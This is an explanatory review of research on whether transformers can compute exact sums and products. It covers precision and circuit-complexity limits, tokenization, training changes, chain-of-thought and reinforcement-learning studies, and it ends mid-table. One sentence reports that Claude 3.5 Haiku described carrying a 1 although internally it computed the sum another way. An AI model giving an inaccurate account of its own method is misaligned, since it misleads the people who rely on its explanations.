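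Multiplying two 20-digit numbers shows why precision matters. The fullest column in the long multiplication contains 20 products of single digits, each at most 81, so its total can reach 1,620. Storing every whole number up to that total takes 11 bits, but the common 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps only 8 significant bits and can't store every whole number above 256. A network can get around this by splitting the total between several neurons, but this makes the method more complicated.

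Feng and colleagues trained small transformers with three or five layers. Both 32-bit and bfloat16 versions got more than 94% of two-number additions right at lengths up to 32 digits. On multiplication and on adding three numbers, the bfloat16 versions began to fail at shorter lengths than the 32-bit versions did. Reducing Llama 3.1 8B from bfloat16 to 4 bits also made it worse at arithmetic, and its accuracy at adding three numbers fell by up to nearly 20%.

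These results are useful to anyone who wants to run a model cheaply, but they don't directly test the theorem about adding many numbers, which applies when the quantity of numbers keeps growing. Adding three numbers takes only two successive additions, and a low-precision network can do both. The experiments instead suggest that coarse rounding makes good methods harder to learn or less reliable.

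The proofs also help answer Zhang's objection that a transformer's layers can only approximate exact operations. Feng and colleagues do use approximate parts, such as a network with four hidden neurons that multiplies two numbers to within any chosen error, given enough precision. But each digit of an answer must be a whole number, so if the network computes 6.98 instead of 7, rounding to the nearest digit removes the error. An approximate network can therefore give exact answers, provided its errors stay small enough.

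Any real model uses a fixed number of bits, so no single model can directly multiply numbers of every length. But for any maximum length, there is a network large enough to get every sum and product right, so this limit doesn't explain mistakes on short numbers. A model's failure on a 20-digit sum isn't evidence that transformers can't do such sums.

### Where a fixed number of layers runs out

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves the main limit on direct answers. It assumes that the values inside a transformer have a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the input's length. If such a transformer answers immediately, it can solve only problems in TC⁰, whatever its weights. Unless TC⁰ is much more powerful than most theorists believe, such a transformer can't reliably solve large systems of linear equations, for example.

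Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that this limit comes from the same design that makes training efficient. A transformer processes all the tokens of a text in parallel, which suits modern hardware but leaves few sequential steps. They speculate that any equally parallel design would have similar limits.

A long calculation can require few sequential steps. For example, a network can add a thousand numbers in any order or grouping, so it can do much of the work at the same time. Feng and colleagues' standard-precision network needs only a fixed number of layers for this. The running totals that models got wrong in Sinha and colleagues' test therefore didn't require too many sequential steps for a transformer.

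Suppose instead that someone lines up five different cups and carries out a long list of swaps, such as "swap the first and third". We would naturally find the final order by following the swaps one at a time. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), combining a long list of such rearrangements is impossible in AC⁰, and researchers widely believe it is impossible in TC⁰ too. A transformer that answers directly could handle a short list, but a long enough list would need more layers than it has.

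Nobody has proved the stronger claim. As Kolaitis and Sengupta point out, it is still possible that TC⁰ contains every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length). Few theorists expect this, but the limits on tasks like the cups and linear equations depend on it being false.

The theorem also does not establish how long a problem must be before a particular model fails. It applies to perfect answers on sufficiently large inputs, so a model with many layers might still handle every case that matters in practice.

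### What written steps add

The limit on direct answers no longer applies once a model can read its own working. After each swap, it can write down the new order of the cups, so the next step needs only the latest order and one more swap. The number of steps the model can do in sequence then grows with the length of the working.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the number of steps a model writes before answering affects which problems it can solve. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, the steps add little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can solve problems like the cups. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that also grows as a fixed power of the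 length.

Their proof has the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape. A Turing machine can carry out any algorithm. The transformer has no tape, but it can reconstruct one from its own text:

1. For each step of the machine, it writes down what the machine put on the tape and which way it moved.
2. It adds up the earlier moves to find the machine's current position.
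3. It looks back to the last time the machine was there and reads what it wrote.
4. It uses that symbol to decide on the next step.

In this way, *t* written steps can reproduce *t* steps of the machine. The proof assumes a simplified form of attention and a small change to how the network rescales its values. More recently, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) report that a transformer with the softmax attention used in practice can imitate any Turing machine if it can write as many steps as it needs.

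A transformer can also get more steps without writing them out. A looped transformer does this by running the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) proves that looping can reproduce any deterministic calculation that written steps allow, with as many repetitions as there are written steps. The arithmetic would still come from learned weights, so a looped model isn't necessarily a hybrid system.

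### Does irreducibility rule out learned arithmetic?

Wolfram's theoretical argument for giving ChatGPT an outside tool was that some processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find the result is to carry out every step. If he is right, a network with a fixed number of layers can't directly give the result of an irreducible process that runs for long enough. This fits well with the results on direct answers, although computational irreducibility is a broader and less precise idea than a circuit class.

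It doesn't explain the mistakes he used as examples, because those calculations have shortcuts that an irreducible process lacks. Carry lookahead is one such shortcut. Repeated squaring is another, and it reduces the work for 3 to the power 73 from 72 multiplications to eight, which a network could do in a fixed number of layers. A short formula gives the distance from Chicago to Tokyo once we know where the two cities are.

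Irreducibility also doesn't prevent a model from doing a long calculation in writing. The model can carry out each step, as a Turing machine does, or write a program for a computer to run. Wolfram|Alpha, like any other program, would also have to go through the steps of an irreducible process.

The computer's practical advantage is that its steps are faster and more reliable. A model that writes one token per step, at 100 tokens a second, would take nearly three hours to finish a million-step calculation, while an ordinary processor could finish in a fraction of a second. To have a 90% chance of getting every step right, the model could average only about one uncorrected error per ten million tokens. Speed and accuracy are therefore strong reasons to use a tool for very long calculations, but they don't determine what a transformer can compute in principle.

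### Possible does not mean learned

A public contest run in 2026 by the researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos shows how few parameters a transformer needs for addition. Entrants try to build the smallest transformer that can add two numbers of up to ten digits with at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 random pairs. They can set the weights by hand or train them with a general method. The smallest hand-set network on his leaderboard has 10 parameters, and the smallest trained one has 62. Both have a single layer and got every test sum right.

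The rules let entrants reverse the digits, which makes carrying easier. Also, 10,000 correct sums don't prove that a network gets every sum right. Still, these networks are tiny compared with language models that have billions of parameters and make mistakes on similar sums. Papailiopoulos explains the difference between 10 and 62 by noting that training may not be able to find the hand-set weights.

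Large language models seem to learn only part of carry lookahead. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel and colleagues found that the models they tested use only the next column to the right to predict a carry. When two random numbers are added, that column is enough unless its digits total 9, which happens about one time in ten. With three numbers, it leaves the carry uncertain about one time in five. The models failed in just these cases, where the carry depends on columns further away.

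## Can changes in training teach long addition and multiplication?

If a transformer can represent an exact method but learns only part of it through ordinary training, the obvious fix is to change the training. Researchers have reordered the digits, marked each digit's position, supplied far more examples and trained networks to track intermediate results. Several of these changes produce near-perfect accuracy where ordinary training fails, though mostly in small networks that do only arithmetic.

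### Grouping digits from the right

The easiest change only moves the points where a number splits into tokens. Singh and Strouse tried it on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which group digits in threes from the left. They couldn't retrain these models, so they put commas between groups of three digits, counting from the right, which forces the tokenizer to split there. Each model added 90 pairs of seven- to nine-digit numbers after seeing eight solved examples.

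| Model (March 2023 version) | Groups from the left | Groups from the right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.6% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4 | 84.4% | 98.9% |

Most of the difference comes from sums whose answer has more digits than either number, such as 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. Grouping the digits in threes from the left splits the numbers into 830 208 0 and 352 945 6, and the answer into 118 315 36. The 830 is in units of ten thousand but the 118 is in units of a hundred thousand, so the groups in the answer don't line up with those in the question. Every group lines up when the numbers are written with commas, as in 8,302,080 + 3,529,456 = 11,831,536.

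On sums like this, GPT-3.5's accuracy was only 8.25% when digits were grouped from the left. In its wrong answers, the first three digits were always right and the fourth was always wrong. The number of carries made no clear difference. Singh and Strouse take these regular errors as a sign that the model follows a systematic but flawed method and isn't just matching similar sums.

Gwern had conceded that commas might help only because people often use them when writing out arithmetic. Singh and Strouse tested this by replacing the commas with spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs. These worked about as well, even though people rarely write numbers in forms like 8#302#080. They also tested whether the extra tokens helped by allowing the model more computation. Separators that grouped the digits from the left added just as many tokens but didn't help.

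This is better evidence about tokens than comparing different companies' models, because the model stays the same. It shows that misaligned tokens reduce accuracy, but aligning them doesn't eliminate errors. On a larger set of 1,300 sums with digits grouped from the right, GPT-3.5 made 25 errors. Of these, 24 were carry errors, in which the last digit of a token, which receives the carry from the next group, was off by one.

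### Writing the answer backwards

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, trained a small network with 10.6 million parameters from scratch, so they could change the training itself. Each digit was a separate token. When they trained it on ordinary sums of numbers with up to three digits, such as 128 + 367 = 495, accuracy levelled off a little above 85%, even with 10,000 examples. When they reversed the digits of each answer, so that the same sum became 128 + 367 = 594, accuracy rose sharply between 1,000 and 4,000 examples and reached nearly 100%.

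Reversing the answer puts the ones digit first, where the carries start, so each new digit depends only on its own column and one carry. When Lee and colleagues increased the length of the numbers to ten digits, the ordinary format needed more and more training examples as the numbers got longer, while the reversed format needed about as many at every length.

Showing the working in the training data further reduced the number of examples needed, to about 2,000 with brief notes of each digit and carry and about 1,000 with full explanations. But the network didn't always rely on the notes. When the digits and carries in the notes were random, it needed more examples but still learned to add perfectly.

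They also tested what the network had learned by leaving some numbers or digits out of the training data. It could still add correctly when they left out 500 numbers, about half of those up to 999, so it wasn't just memorising sums. When they left out the digit 5 in the ones place only, the network trained on reversed answers correctly answered just 66% of sums with a 5 there. It had seen plenty of fives in the tens and hundreds, but it didn't fully apply what it had learned there to the ones.

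Length was a bigger problem. The networks did badly on sums longer than those in training, and a network trained on every length except one did badly on the missing length. Lee and colleagues conclude that their networks learned a mapping tied to the training lengths rather than a flexible algorithm.

### Marking each digit's place

Networks have trouble with length partly because they have to find the digits that belong in the same column. An ordinary position code numbers the tokens from the start of the text. In 478+326, the two ones digits are the third and seventh tokens, but in 4780+3260 they are the fourth and ninth. A network that has learned the positions for one length may therefore match the wrong digits at another.

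*Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024) presents Abacus Embeddings, a position code that marks each digit's place within its number. Digits in the same column then have the same mark, however long the numbers are. The researchers trained networks on numbers of up to 10, 20, 30 or 40 digits and tested them on every pair of lengths up to 100 digits each. Ni reports that training on 20-digit numbers was enough for the networks to add 100-digit ones.

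Unlike the networks that only reversed the answer, these could add numbers five times as long as any in training. This is evidence against Marcus's prediction that accuracy will always drop on problems unlike the training examples, at least for addition. But the position code is only part of the reason, because the researchers combined it with a looped transformer, which has more steps for passing carries along.

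Other researchers have changed how a network represents numbers. Ni describes xVal, which uses a single token for all numbers and multiplies that token's vector by the number's value, so the vector for 8 is twice the vector for 4. This keeps numbers in order of size, which suits scientific measurements, but it preserves exact digits poorly. The vectors for 5,000,000 and 5,000,001 are almost identical, and a network that rounds its values coarsely can't distinguish them.

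Another scheme, BitTokens, gives the network the ones and zeros that a computer uses to store a number in floating-point form. The common 64-bit version can store every whole number up to about nine quadrillion (16 digits) exactly, so it could help with everyday calculations, but it can't represent most hundred-digit numbers exactly.

### Why the middle of a product is hard

Reversing the digits almost solved three-digit addition, but it doesn't solve multiplication. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, wrote every number with its ones digit first. Small transformers with ordinary training, which had to answer without writing out steps, still got only about 1% of products of two four-digit numbers right. By mid-2026 the best commercial models could multiply much longer numbers, often by writing out steps.

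To see the difficulty, call the digits of the first number a₃a₂a₁a₀ and those of the second b₃b₂b₁b₀, where a₀ and b₀ are the ones digits. The digit of the product in place k depends on a running sum:

ĉₖ = (the sum of all products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + rₖ₋₁

Here rₖ₋₁ is the carry from the place to the right, which is zero for the ones. The digit to write is the remainder when ĉₖ is divided by 10, and the next carry, rₖ, is the whole-number part of ĉₖ/10. For 8331 × 5015, the calculation goes like this:

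| Place k | Products of digits | Carry received | Running sum ĉₖ | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ones) | 1×5 = 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 3×5 + 1×1 = 16 | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| 2 | 3×5 + 3×1 + 1×0 = 18 | 1 | 19 | 9 |
| 3 | 8×5 + 3×1 + 3×0 + 1×5 = 48 | 1 | 49 | 9 |
| 4 | 8×1 + 3×0 + 3×5 = 23 | 4 | 27 | 7 |
| 5 | 8×0 + 3×5 = 15 | 2 | 17 | 7 |
| 6 | 8×5 = 40 | 1 | 41 | 1 |
| 7 | none | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Reading the last column from the bottom gives 41,779,965. The thousands digit (k = 3) depends on four products in its own column and on the carry into that column, which depends on six more. Together, these ten products involve every digit of both numbers.

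Carries are also harder to recover in multiplication than in addition. If a network adding two numbers has written 5 under 8 and 7, it can infer that the column carried 1. In multiplication, the written digit leaves many more possibilities. A 9 in the thousands place could come from a running sum of 9, 49 or 149, and carries can be as large as 35 when both numbers have four digits. The network has to recompute the running sum or store it.

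### How Bai and colleagues fixed it

They trained two-layer networks on 80,800 products and tested them on 1,000 new ones. Accuracy stayed at about 1% when they used 12 layers or trained the two-layer network for longer. But the two-layer network got about 81% of individual digits right, so a score with partial credit would have hidden most of the failure.

The network learned the ones digit, the tens digit and the leading digit almost immediately, and the hundreds digit later. It never learned the four digits in between (k = 3 to 6). The leading digit is probably easy because a rough estimate is usually enough to find it. For example, 8331 × 5015 is a little more than 8000 × 5000, or 40 million, so the answer begins with 4. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) found a similar pattern in multiplication, with accuracy above 95% at both ends of the answer but only about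 10% in the middle, the rate expected from random guessing.

Bai and colleagues think ordinary training gets stuck because it improves a network by small changes to its weights, and no small change helps with the middle digits. This makes sense, because knowing only some of the products in a column is almost useless. A network that has found three of the four products for the thousands place can't predict the last digit of their total much better than chance.

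The researchers found two ways around this obstacle. One is implicit chain of thought, a method others had developed. The network first trained on examples with written steps. For 12 × 34, the steps were 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, with a running total of 408. In each pass through the training data, the researchers removed eight more tokens from the start of the steps, until only the question and answer remained. After 13 passes, the two-layer network got all 1,000 test products right without writing any steps.

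The other way uses no written steps. The researchers attached a simple readout to the network's second layer and trained it to predict the running sum ĉₖ as the network wrote each digit. For 8331 × 5015, the targets would be 5, 16, 19, 49, 27, 17, 41 and 4. Training penalised errors in these sums as well as in the digits. This raised accuracy to 99%, and the network learned the middle digits last.

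Both successful networks had only two layers, so the failed one was large enough for the task and failed because of how it learned. But a score of 100% on 1,000 products doesn't prove that a network is exact, since its true error rate could still be up to about three in a thousand. The results also cover only products of two four-digit numbers, so they don't show that either network learned a method for longer numbers.

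### Storing and retrieving products

According to the University of Chicago's account, the network trained with implicit chain of thought stores products of digits in one layer and retrieves them in the next. Bai and colleagues found that attention both stores and retrieves the products, keeping information about each one at a particular position in the text.

For example, the hundreds digit of 8331 × 5015 depends on the products 3×5, 3×1 and 1×0, and on a carry from earlier products. The first layer stores 3×5 at b₀, the ones digit of the second number, and 3×1 and 1×0 at b₂, its hundreds digit. It stores products for the carry at the position where the network writes the ones digit of the answer. When the network is about to write the hundreds digit, the second layer reads these intermediate results from the network's internal vectors at those positions, although the text there contains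 only ordinary digits.

The researchers checked this by changing one digit of a question and measuring the effect on each digit of the answer. In the successful network, the middle digits of the answer responded to the digits they depend on, but in the failed network they did not respond to some of them. A probe could also read the running sum much more accurately from the successful network.

That network also arranged the digits in a regular shape, using repeating patterns with periods of 10, 5 and 2, much like the circles in GPT-J. The even digits formed one pentagon and the odd digits another. The failed network showed no obvious pattern.

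### Fifty million examples

*GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2023) took a cruder approach, training MathGLM, the model that Marcus criticised in 2023, on 50 million arithmetic records. Many of these were long expressions that the model had to solve one operation at a time, but it had to give the product of each multiplication in a single step. Each digit was a separate token, and the digits were in the usual order. The table shows how well models of different sizes multiplied two numbers of equal length.

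| Parameters | Three digits | Four digits | Five digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 77.8% | 79.7% | 41.6% |
| 100 million | 91.4% | 80.4% | 55.6% |
| 500 million | 93.7% | 90.0% | 59.6% |
| 2 billion | 98.3% | 94.9% | 89.9% |

Even the smallest model did far better on four-digit products than Bai and colleagues' network did with ordinary training. So transformers can learn much of multiplication without special hints, given enough examples. The largest model still got one four-digit product in twenty wrong, which Bai and colleagues cite as evidence that ordinary training levels off.

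Memorising can't explain these scores. There are 8.1 billion ways to pair two five-digit numbers, and 50 million records with at most ten operations each could include no more than about 6% of them. The model had to generalise to get most of its correct five-digit products.

Its mistakes were often small. For example, it gave 3626 × 8919 as 32,330,294 instead of 32,340,294. The wrong digit is in the middle, where Bai and colleagues' network also failed.

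The scores that Marcus used against the model are harder to interpret. He took 85.16% as its accuracy on five-digit multiplication, but that figure comes from a test that mixes several operations. On the same test, accuracy fell to 67.69% with eight digits and 41.05% with twelve. That decline is no steeper than the one occasional slips in the school method would produce, to about 66% at eight digits and 40% at twelve.

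The close match is partly luck, since the problems weren't all multiplications. The test also can't show what would happen beyond the training data, because Yang and colleagues had added 50,000 records with longer numbers, up to 12 digits.

General training techniques may also offer a middle way between a special training target and a huge amount of data. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) describes earlier work that raised accuracy on five-digit products from 0% to 99.9% by combining techniques such as reversing the answer, adding layers, starting with short problems and balancing the examples. None of these requires telling the network the running sum, but the result applies only to problems of a fixed length.

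### A multiplier with 321 parameters

Wei argues that multiplication looks hard for neural networks because researchers lay it out as a line of text. On paper, long multiplication involves only neighbouring digits at each step. Wei's system recreates this on a grid, using binary numbers (ones and zeros). Each cell starts with the product of one digit from each number, which is 1 if both digits are 1 and 0 otherwise.

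The network is a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells all update at the same time according to their neighbours. At every step:

1. The products move diagonally towards the first column, which brings together those that belong in the same place.
2. Each cell in the first column keeps its remainder after division by 2 and passes the rest to the next cell as a carry.
3. The system rounds every cell to a whole number, so small errors can't build up.

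When nothing changes any more, the first column contains the answer. Multiplying 5 by 7, for example, takes six steps.

Wei trained the network for 15 seconds on numbers of two to six binary digits. It then got every test right at every length tried, up to 4,096 binary digits (about 1,230 decimal digits). Wei tested each of the longer lengths on 50 random pairs, so this doesn't prove that the network works at every length. But a proof may be feasible. If the network follows the rule exactly, no cell ever holds a number above 3, so a cell and its neighbours can form at most about two million patterns, all of which a computer could check.

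The 321-parameter network had little left to learn because Wei supplied most of the method. An ordinary program multiplies the digits and arranges the results before the network starts. Training gave the network the correct next grid for each step. The network also received an extra input showing whether each cell was odd or even, which is the information binary carrying requires.

Given the same grid and training, a transformer with 6,625 parameters learned to predict single steps perfectly but failed when it had to repeat them on larger grids. Wei's result therefore shows how much a suitable inductive bias can achieve, but not that a language model could learn to multiply this way.

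### Do these changes count as tuning?

Reversed digits, place markers and the running-sum target all count as tuning in the sense used here. Wei's system is closer to a hybrid, because explicit rules multiply the digits, round the cells and repeat the steps, while the network supplies only the rule for moving and carrying. Wei calls this kind of system "natively neuro-symbolic".

The running-sum target is an odd kind of tuning, though, because someone has to write a program that calculates the correct running sum for every training example, and that program can already multiply perfectly. The experiment is valuable because it shows where ordinary training fails, but running the program directly is a much simpler way to multiply.

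A training target designed for multiplication gives no guidance on square roots or compound interest, which fits Wolfram's complaint that each fix helps only with problems of its own kind. According to the University of Chicago's account, the solution is specific to the task, but the researchers expect later work to find more general methods. Place markers are useful for any calculation done in columns, but they don't help a model choose the right formula.

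Implicit chain of thought is more promising as a general method because the procedure for removing the intermediate steps doesn't depend on multiplication. It needs worked examples, but in principle researchers could use it for any task whose steps they can write out, although the experiment described here tested only one task.

A comparison with schoolchildren supports tuning only up to a point. Nobody expects a child to invent long multiplication from a list of questions and answers. A teacher who says "write the carry here" is supplying an intermediate target, so a special training signal could be seen as ordinary teaching. But a child who has learned the method on four-digit numbers can use it on six-digit ones, even if slowly and with mistakes, and Bai and colleagues did not show that for their networks.

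### Models that are already trained

Most of these experiments started with an untrained network. Ni points out that many of the changes require training from scratch, and that those developers can apply to a trained model often don't help it. Ni bases this on several studies, including the 2024 one that introduced the Number Cookbook. The same studies found that plain fine-tuning on varied numerical examples does help trained models.

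When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, reversing the answers gave worse results than the ordinary format, although it had worked very well for a small network. GPT-3 had already been trained on a great deal of arithmetic written the usual way, and the new format conflicted with what it had learned. Their small networks also learned longer sums fastest when the format stayed the same.

Other changes are impractical because they replace parts that the rest of the model depends on. To use xVal, developers would need to replace the model's input and output for every number token, which Ni estimates would cost about as much as the model's original training.

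So the obstacle is partly timing and cost. It matters a great deal to a hospital or bank that wants to improve a finished model, but less to a company that regularly trains new models and could build in better tokens or position codes. Even then, changes that helped small networks may not help as much in a model that also has to handle dates, prices and software versions.

Fine-tuning on many kinds of numerical problems is the most dependable of these options for a model that is already trained. Ni warns that the improvement may not extend to numbers outside the range of the training examples.

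## How much do written steps help?

A finished model can often calculate better if it writes out its working, and this needs no retraining. To find 47 × 36, for example, a model can split both numbers into tens and ones:

- 40 × 30 = 1,200
- 40 × 6 = 240
- 7 × 30 = 210
- 7 × 6 = 42
- 1,200 + 240 = 1,440
- 1,440 + 210 = 1,650
- 1,650 + 42 = 1,692

Each line is no harder than a times-table entry or a short sum. Once the network has written 1,200, that number becomes part of its input, and later passes can use it just as they use the question. The written steps split one long calculation into seven short ones, each with its own passes through the layers. This illustrates the theoretical result that written steps lift the limit on direct answers.

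Writing a number down also rounds it. The network's internal value for a carry may only be close to 1, but once the model has written "carry 1", the next step starts from exactly 1. But if the internal value rounds to the wrong digit, the next step starts from a carry that is off by at least 1.

### Scratchpads and worked examples

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of written steps, which they called a scratchpad, in *Show Your Work*. They fine-tuned models with between 2 million and 1 billion parameters on 100,000 addition problems using numbers of up to eight digits. For 29 + 57, the scratchpad showed that 9 + 7 gives 6 and carries 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8 and carries 0.

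Models with a scratchpad learned to add once they were above a certain size, while models trained on the answers alone did not, even at the largest size. The difference was clearest on sums of nine and ten digits, which were longer than any in the training data. The models without a scratchpad failed completely on these sums, but those with one improved with size.

Written steps didn't make every calculation reliable. Nye and colleagues also tested models on evaluating short polynomials, such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1. An 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to answer directly got 31.8% right, and one fine-tuned to write out each term got 50.7%. On a harder task, predicting the output of real Python programs, models with only 374 programs to learn from did worse with a scratchpad than with direct answers (5% against 10%).

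Large models don't need special training to benefit from written steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight word problems with worked solutions in the prompt, then asked a new question. On GSM8K, the set of school problems that Apple later adapted, this more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models. Most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did worse with steps than without, because their working was fluent but illogical. On one-step problems, written steps helped little or not at all, whatever the model's size.

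Wei and colleagues then tested why written steps help. They had the model write a row of dots in place of the steps, to see whether the extra tokens help only by giving the network more computation. They also had it write the steps after the answer, to see whether the steps help only by making the model recall relevant knowledge. Neither variant did better than answering directly. Writing just an equation helped with easy problems but hardly at all with GSM8K.

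In one of their examples, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong game and 25% more in the next 20. When asked for only an equation, Google's LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 and gave its value as 6. The expression equals 9, the correct total, but only by coincidence, because it takes 25% of the minutes instead of the points. When the model wrote out the steps, it first calculated that Mike scored 4 × 1.25 = 5 points in the second half, then added 4 and 5.

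Wei and colleagues also read 50 of LaMDA's wrong solutions. In 46% of them, the working was right apart from a minor fault such as a miscalculation or a missing step. The other 54% contained errors in understanding the question or incoherent reasoning, which more accurate arithmetic would not have fixed.

### Four digits, nine digits, fifteen digits

By 2024, language models routinely wrote out their steps, and long multiplication had become a popular test of this method. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, said in AIhub's interview *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024) that GPT-4o struggled to multiply four-digit numbers. OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it replies, struggled only beyond nine digits.

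Deng saw this as a big improvement that still left a major flaw. He argued that a student who can multiply nine-digit numbers can easily move on to ten digits because the student has understood the method. A language model trained to multiply numbers of up to nine digits typically can't.

The comparison slightly overestimates the student. Multiplying two nine-digit numbers on paper takes 81 single-digit products and a lot of adding, and many students who know the method would still make a mistake somewhere. *Beyond Accuracy* (April 2026) found a similar limit: leading models got more than half of multiplications right up to eight digits, smaller models' accuracy collapsed at four, and all failed at 15. As with MathGLM, occasional mistakes in applying a sound method could explain much of that decline. If independent mistakes were its only source of error, a model that scored 50% at eight digits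 would score about 9% at 15.

Models can also multiply larger numbers than before. In June 2026, the best three models in *LLM Mental Math* multiplied two nine-digit numbers correctly every time. Four-digit products no longer require written steps. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) found that GPT-5.5 got 98.5% of them right without any.

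Unfamiliar notation is still a problem, at least for smaller models. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reasoning models, the largest with about 120 billion parameters, on numbers of up to ten digits. Half of the problems were in base 7, where the digits run from 0 to 6 and a column carries at seven, so 5 + 4 is written 12. The school method works the same way in base 7. Each model made 32 attempts at every problem.

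All eight models got every decimal sum right at least once. In base 7 multiplication, the models failed all 32 attempts on 40% of the problems, on average. One model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, left 6% of three-digit base 7 products unsolved and 74% of four-digit ones.

These results fit Zhang's prediction that reasoning models, too, will keep failing on unfamiliar formats, but the failures were of different kinds. The smallest model got only 8% of three-digit base 7 sums right on the first attempt but solved 98% within 32 attempts, so it could evidently do them, though not reliably. The extra attempts are useful only to someone who can tell which answer is right. The model never solved base 7 products of seven or more digits.

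### Rewarding the right answer

Worked examples teach a model to imitate sound working. They give it little practice in recovering from its own mistakes, which it will certainly make. Reinforcement learning provides that practice:

1. The model writes several attempts at a problem, each with its own steps.
2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one.
3. Training adjusts the weights so that the text of the successful attempts becomes more likely and the text of the others less likely.

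Nobody has to specify the steps. If rechecking a column tends to catch errors, attempts that include a recheck will succeed more often, and the model will learn to recheck. The reward can encourage pointless repetition in the same way, because it depends only on the result.

Checking each step can let a solver complete much longer calculations. Liu and colleagues give a hypothetical example with 100 steps, in which half of all attempts at a step fail a check and the solver has to try again. Getting through all 100 steps without a failed attempt would be practically impossible. But if the solver can make up to 12 attempts at each step, and only one in 5,000 results that pass the check is wrong, the whole calculation succeeds more than 95% of the time and takes fewer than 200 attempts on average.

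The accuracy of the check limits how much retries can help. If one in 100 accepted results were wrong, a 100-step calculation would succeed at most 37% of the time, no matter how many retries were allowed. A model that checks its own work may also repeat its mistake, just as a person who misremembers 7 × 8 will get it wrong again when rechecking a sum.

### One model at three stages of training

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, November 2026) shows what reinforcement learning changed in one small model, Olmo 3 7B Instruct. It compares three successive versions, which the model's developers have published. The first was fine-tuned on example replies. The second was also trained to prefer the better of two replies, and the third added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Each version was tested on 384 sums of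 two-, four- and six-digit numbers, once with the answer only and once with written steps.

| Version | Answer only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.1% | 84.1% |
| Preference training added | 83.3% | 80.8% |
| Reinforcement learning added | 86.9% | 93.1% |

Only the final version's improvement is statistically significant, and Dalton could not establish that steps helped it more than they helped the first version. The table also leaves out every problem on which either reply was unfinished after 2,048 tokens. The first version finished both replies for 127 of the 128 six-digit sums, but the final version did so for only 63. After reinforcement learning, the model's working was better but much more likely to be unfinished at that limit.

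All three versions got nearly every two-digit sum right. On six-digit sums, they scored 68.2%, 60.4% and 72.8% across replies with and without steps. Surprisingly, all three scored at least 96.8% when a carry ran through every column. They did worst, at 65.6% to 73.8%, on sums whose digits suggested carries but formed no long chain.

The long chains may have been easy because they are so regular. Of the four-digit sums in the test, Dalton found only 9999 + 1 in the published data for these training stages. The harder sums resemble the close carries in Google's tests.

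Reinforcement learning seems to have affected what the model wrote more than what it represented internally. Probes could read carries from the network's activity about equally well in the first and last versions. But when Dalton gave each version's written steps to the other versions, all three did best with the final version's.

### Does the answer follow from the steps?

After adding 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku explained that it had carried a 1, although its features had computed the sum in a different way. Steps written before an answer could also play no part in producing it, if the network had already computed the answer when it wrote them.

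The experiments show that written steps influence the model's answer, though Dalton did not test directly whether the steps describe its internal method. In one experiment, Dalton gave the first and final versions of the model steps that the first version had written for short sums. In ten cases, those steps ended in a wrong answer to a sum that both versions got right without steps to follow. The first version repeated the wrong answer all ten times and the final version seven times.

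Written steps can evidently make a model less accurate on easy sums. Over the full set of 100 short sums, the first version scored 99% without steps, 89% with its own steps and 96% with the final version's steps.

In another experiment, Dalton prevented the network from reading two lines of its working, the one that produced a carry and the one that used it. The final version's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 53.6%. Hiding two random lines reduced it only to 78.6%. Hiding only the line that used the carry was no more disruptive than hiding a random line, probably because the network could still find the carry in the line before.

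These results come from one small model on short sums, and hiding both lines disturbed other digits as well as the expected one. They still make it hard to argue that written arithmetic has no effect on the answer. However, an answer that relies on the steps will also inherit their errors.

### Long chains of simple additions

Sinha and colleagues had models keep running totals by looking up numbers and adding them one at a time. When the researchers replaced some of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones, even models with more than 200 billion parameters made more mistakes on later turns if they didn't reason first. Telling a model to verify its answers didn't fully prevent these mistakes.

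Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may train models to produce the right answer instead of continuing the pattern of the text, mistakes included. They also suggest that the models' reasoning had less chance to pick up an error because it didn't refer back to the earlier answers.

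Reasoning let models complete much longer calculations in one reply. Without steps, even the very large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add more than six of the looked-up numbers. The table shows the longest lists that 2025 reasoning models could add with at least 80% success. The last column gives the implied error rate, assuming that errors are independent and the model never corrects them.

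| Model | Longest list | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 numbers | 1 in 9,800 steps |
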